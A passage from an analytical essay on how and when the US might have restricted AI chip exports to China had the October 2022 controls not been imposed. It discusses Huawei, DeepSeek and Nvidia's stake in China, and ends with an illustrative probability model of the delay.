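- a wider foreign direct product rule, which could cover any chipmaking machine that contains a chip made with American equipment, with exemptions for Japan, the Netherlands and other partners;
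- 140 additions to the Entity List, most of them Chinese equipment makers and their subsidiaries.

Even without the officials from 2021, the phone would very likely have led to stricter equipment controls. Its effect on AI chips is less clear. TSMC had made the A100 with a 7 nm process, so an opponent of a ban could have argued that China would soon make its own equivalent and that Nvidia should sell there while it still could. Supporters would have answered that making a few such chips didn't mean China could make enough of them. CSIS reports that SMIC had once expected to produce hundreds of thousands of 7 nm wafers a month but was stuck in the low tens of thousands.

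Another discovery concerned AI chips more directly. In October 2024 news broke that TSMC might have unknowingly made chips for Huawei. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) says Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through a shell company. By early November the US government had ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips to China.

The Huawei restrictions dated from 2020, so the same scandal could have happened without the October 2022 rule, though it might have been smaller. If Chinese companies could have bought H100s openly, fewer would have wanted Huawei's AI chips, and Huawei would have had less reason to have so many made in secret.

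### DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with the best American ones. Less than three months later, Trump's government required licenses for the H20. DeepSeek was part of the argument for doing so. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* quotes a group that said the supercomputer behind DeepSeek's earlier V3 model probably broke existing US restrictions. But the trade dispute with China could also explain the timing of the H20 decision, so it can't be attributed to DeepSeek alone.

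People have drawn opposite lessons from DeepSeek. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the controls limited China's computing power but did not stop DeepSeek, because developers can also improve models by making their algorithms more efficient. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company had never lacked money and that the bans on advanced chips were the problem. AI Frontiers adds that DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service after releasing R1, presumably because it had too few chips to meet demand.

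Without the ban, DeepSeek would have trained its models on chips that Nvidia had sold legally. Nobody could then have cited its success as proof that chip bans fail. Its success would have looked like the result of American sales, and the case for stopping those sales would have been much simpler to make.

Without the ban, there might also have been shocks that never happened. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* considers it possible, "perhaps even likely", that China would have built the first cluster of a million AI chips, though this is a judgment rather than a calculation. Even a much smaller cluster would have caused alarm in Washington if it had been the largest in the world. The events that did happen therefore probably understate how many occasions for a ban there would have been.

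By January 2025, however, the decision would have been Trump's, and he would have had no existing limit to tighten.

### Could the delay have become permanent?

The best reason to think so is that Nvidia's business in China grew a great deal. In August 2022 the company told investors that the new license requirement might affect about $400 million of possible sales to China included in its forecast for the current quarter. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* and Converge Digest both reproduce the figure from Nvidia's filing. How much Nvidia would lose depended on whether customers would accept its other products and whether the government would grant licenses.

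In April 2025 Nvidia said in another filing that the H20 restriction would bring charges of up to $5.5 billion. The actual charge was $4.5 billion, according to the company's results for the quarter (NVIDIA, 2025).

It is tempting to divide $5.5 billion by $400 million and conclude that Nvidia's stake had grown about fourteenfold. But the first figure is a write-down of stock and purchase commitments, and the second is a quarter's sales. NVIDIA's results allow a fairer comparison, because the company expected to lose about $8.0 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter:

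$8.0 billion ÷ $0.4 billion = 20.

| | August 2022 | Spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips affected | A100 and H100 | H20 |
| Quarterly sales at risk | About $400 million | About $8.0 billion |
| Charge for stock and commitments | Not part of the $400 million | $5.5 billion forecast, $4.5 billion actual |

By this measure, the sales at stake had grown about twentyfold in less than three years. The lost H20 sales would have made up about 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter, which it forecast at $45 billion without them. Without any controls, Nvidia would have been selling its best products in China instead of the weakened H20, probably for even more revenue.

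With that much to lose, Nvidia could have kept up a long fight. The Wire China reports that its lobbyists struggled to win friends in Washington. A former senior Commerce official recalled that Nvidia "wanted no line to be drawn", and thought it might have done better by arguing about where the line should go. Two more years would have given Nvidia time to learn that approach. The three big American equipment makers had already used it successfully. They cooperated enough to persuade officials that carefully targeted rules would be sufficient, and they kept much of their Chinese business.

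Even in 2022, when far less money was at stake, the government made allowances for Nvidia. According to PC Gamer's *US orders Nvidia to halt sale of $400M worth of GPUs*, within days of the order officials allowed the company to continue developing the H100 and to keep using its Hong Kong operation for logistics until September 2023.

Inertia would have helped Nvidia as well. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that strict controls may not work and would needlessly cut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. Without a ban already in place, people who held this view would only have had to persuade the government to do nothing, rather than to loosen an existing policy as they did in fact. The article's claim that AI progress had reached a plateau has not held up, but the commercial argument doesn't depend on it.

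But the sales that made Nvidia richer would also have made the trade harder for Washington to ignore. China reportedly imported about a million of Nvidia's weakened chips legally in 2024, according to AI Frontiers, and a million full-strength chips would have attracted far more attention. Nvidia's wealth also didn't stop the Trump administration from restricting the H20 in April 2025, although the company got the decision reversed within months. Congress was moving toward stricter controls too, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several export control bills in April 2026, according to Chatham House. So Nvidia's growing stake seems more likely to have delayed a ban, weakened it or made it easy to reverse than to have prevented one forever.

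### An illustrative calculation of the delay

There appears to be no published estimate of how much later the ban would have come. The closest published work is about consequences, such as the CSIS remark about a million-chip cluster. AI Frontiers also offers a counterfactual about chipmaking, in which SMIC, with EUV machines, would probably have become a larger producer of AI chips than any company except TSMC.

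A simple model can at least show what a given opinion about the chances of a ban implies. Suppose the United States had not banned AI chip exports to China in October 2022, and the chance of a ban was 20 percent in the next year and 40 percent in each year after that, as long as none had happened yet. These rates are guesses for illustration.

The chance of getting through the first year without a ban is 0.8. The chance of getting through two years is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and through three years it is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.288. The average number of full years without a ban is the sum of all these chances, because each year adds to the total only if it passes without one:

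0.8 + 0.48 + 0.288 + … = 0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2 years.

The same method gives different answers for other rates.

| Yearly chance of a ban | Calculation | Average full years without one |
|---|---|---|
| 40% every year | 0.6 ÷ 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 20% in the first year, then 40% | 0.8 ÷ 0.4 | 2 |
| 20% every year | 0.8 ÷ 0.2 | 4 |
| 20%, then 40%, then 10% from the third year on | 0.8 + 0.48 + (0.48 × 0.9) ÷ 0.1 | 5.6 |

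The model counts only full years. If the ban came, on average, halfway through the next year, each figure would be half a year higher.

A low chance of a ban in the first year fits the resistance from the Treasury and the Commerce Department, the lack of an obvious sponsor and the time BIS needs to write a rule. A higher chance afterwards fits the attention ChatGPT brought to AI and the other departments' strict position in 2023.

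The government tightened its controls on AI hardware in 2023, 2024 and 2025, but that may not justify a rate well above 40 percent. Each time it was extending an existing policy, and in the first two cases some of the officials whom this scenario removes were still in government. The last row of the table assumes instead that Nvidia's growing influence and Trump's return would have made a ban much less likely from late 2024 on. This raises the average delay from 2 years to 5.6, but the chance of a ban in the first two years stays at 52 percent.

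None of these rows allows for a ban that never comes. Any such chance, however small, makes the average delay infinite, because one of the possible delays then has no end. One way around this is to count only a limited period. With a 10 percent chance of no ban ever and the original rates otherwise, the average delay over the first ten years is about

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 years.

The ten-year limit is arbitrary, so the chance of a ban by a given date is more useful. With the same assumptions, that chance is about 47 percent (0.9 × 0.52) by October 2024 and about 74 percent by October 2026. Those figures seem reasonable given the evidence. They mean roughly even odds of a ban by the end of Biden's term, and about one chance in four that Chinese companies could still buy any AI chip they wanted four years after the actual rule.
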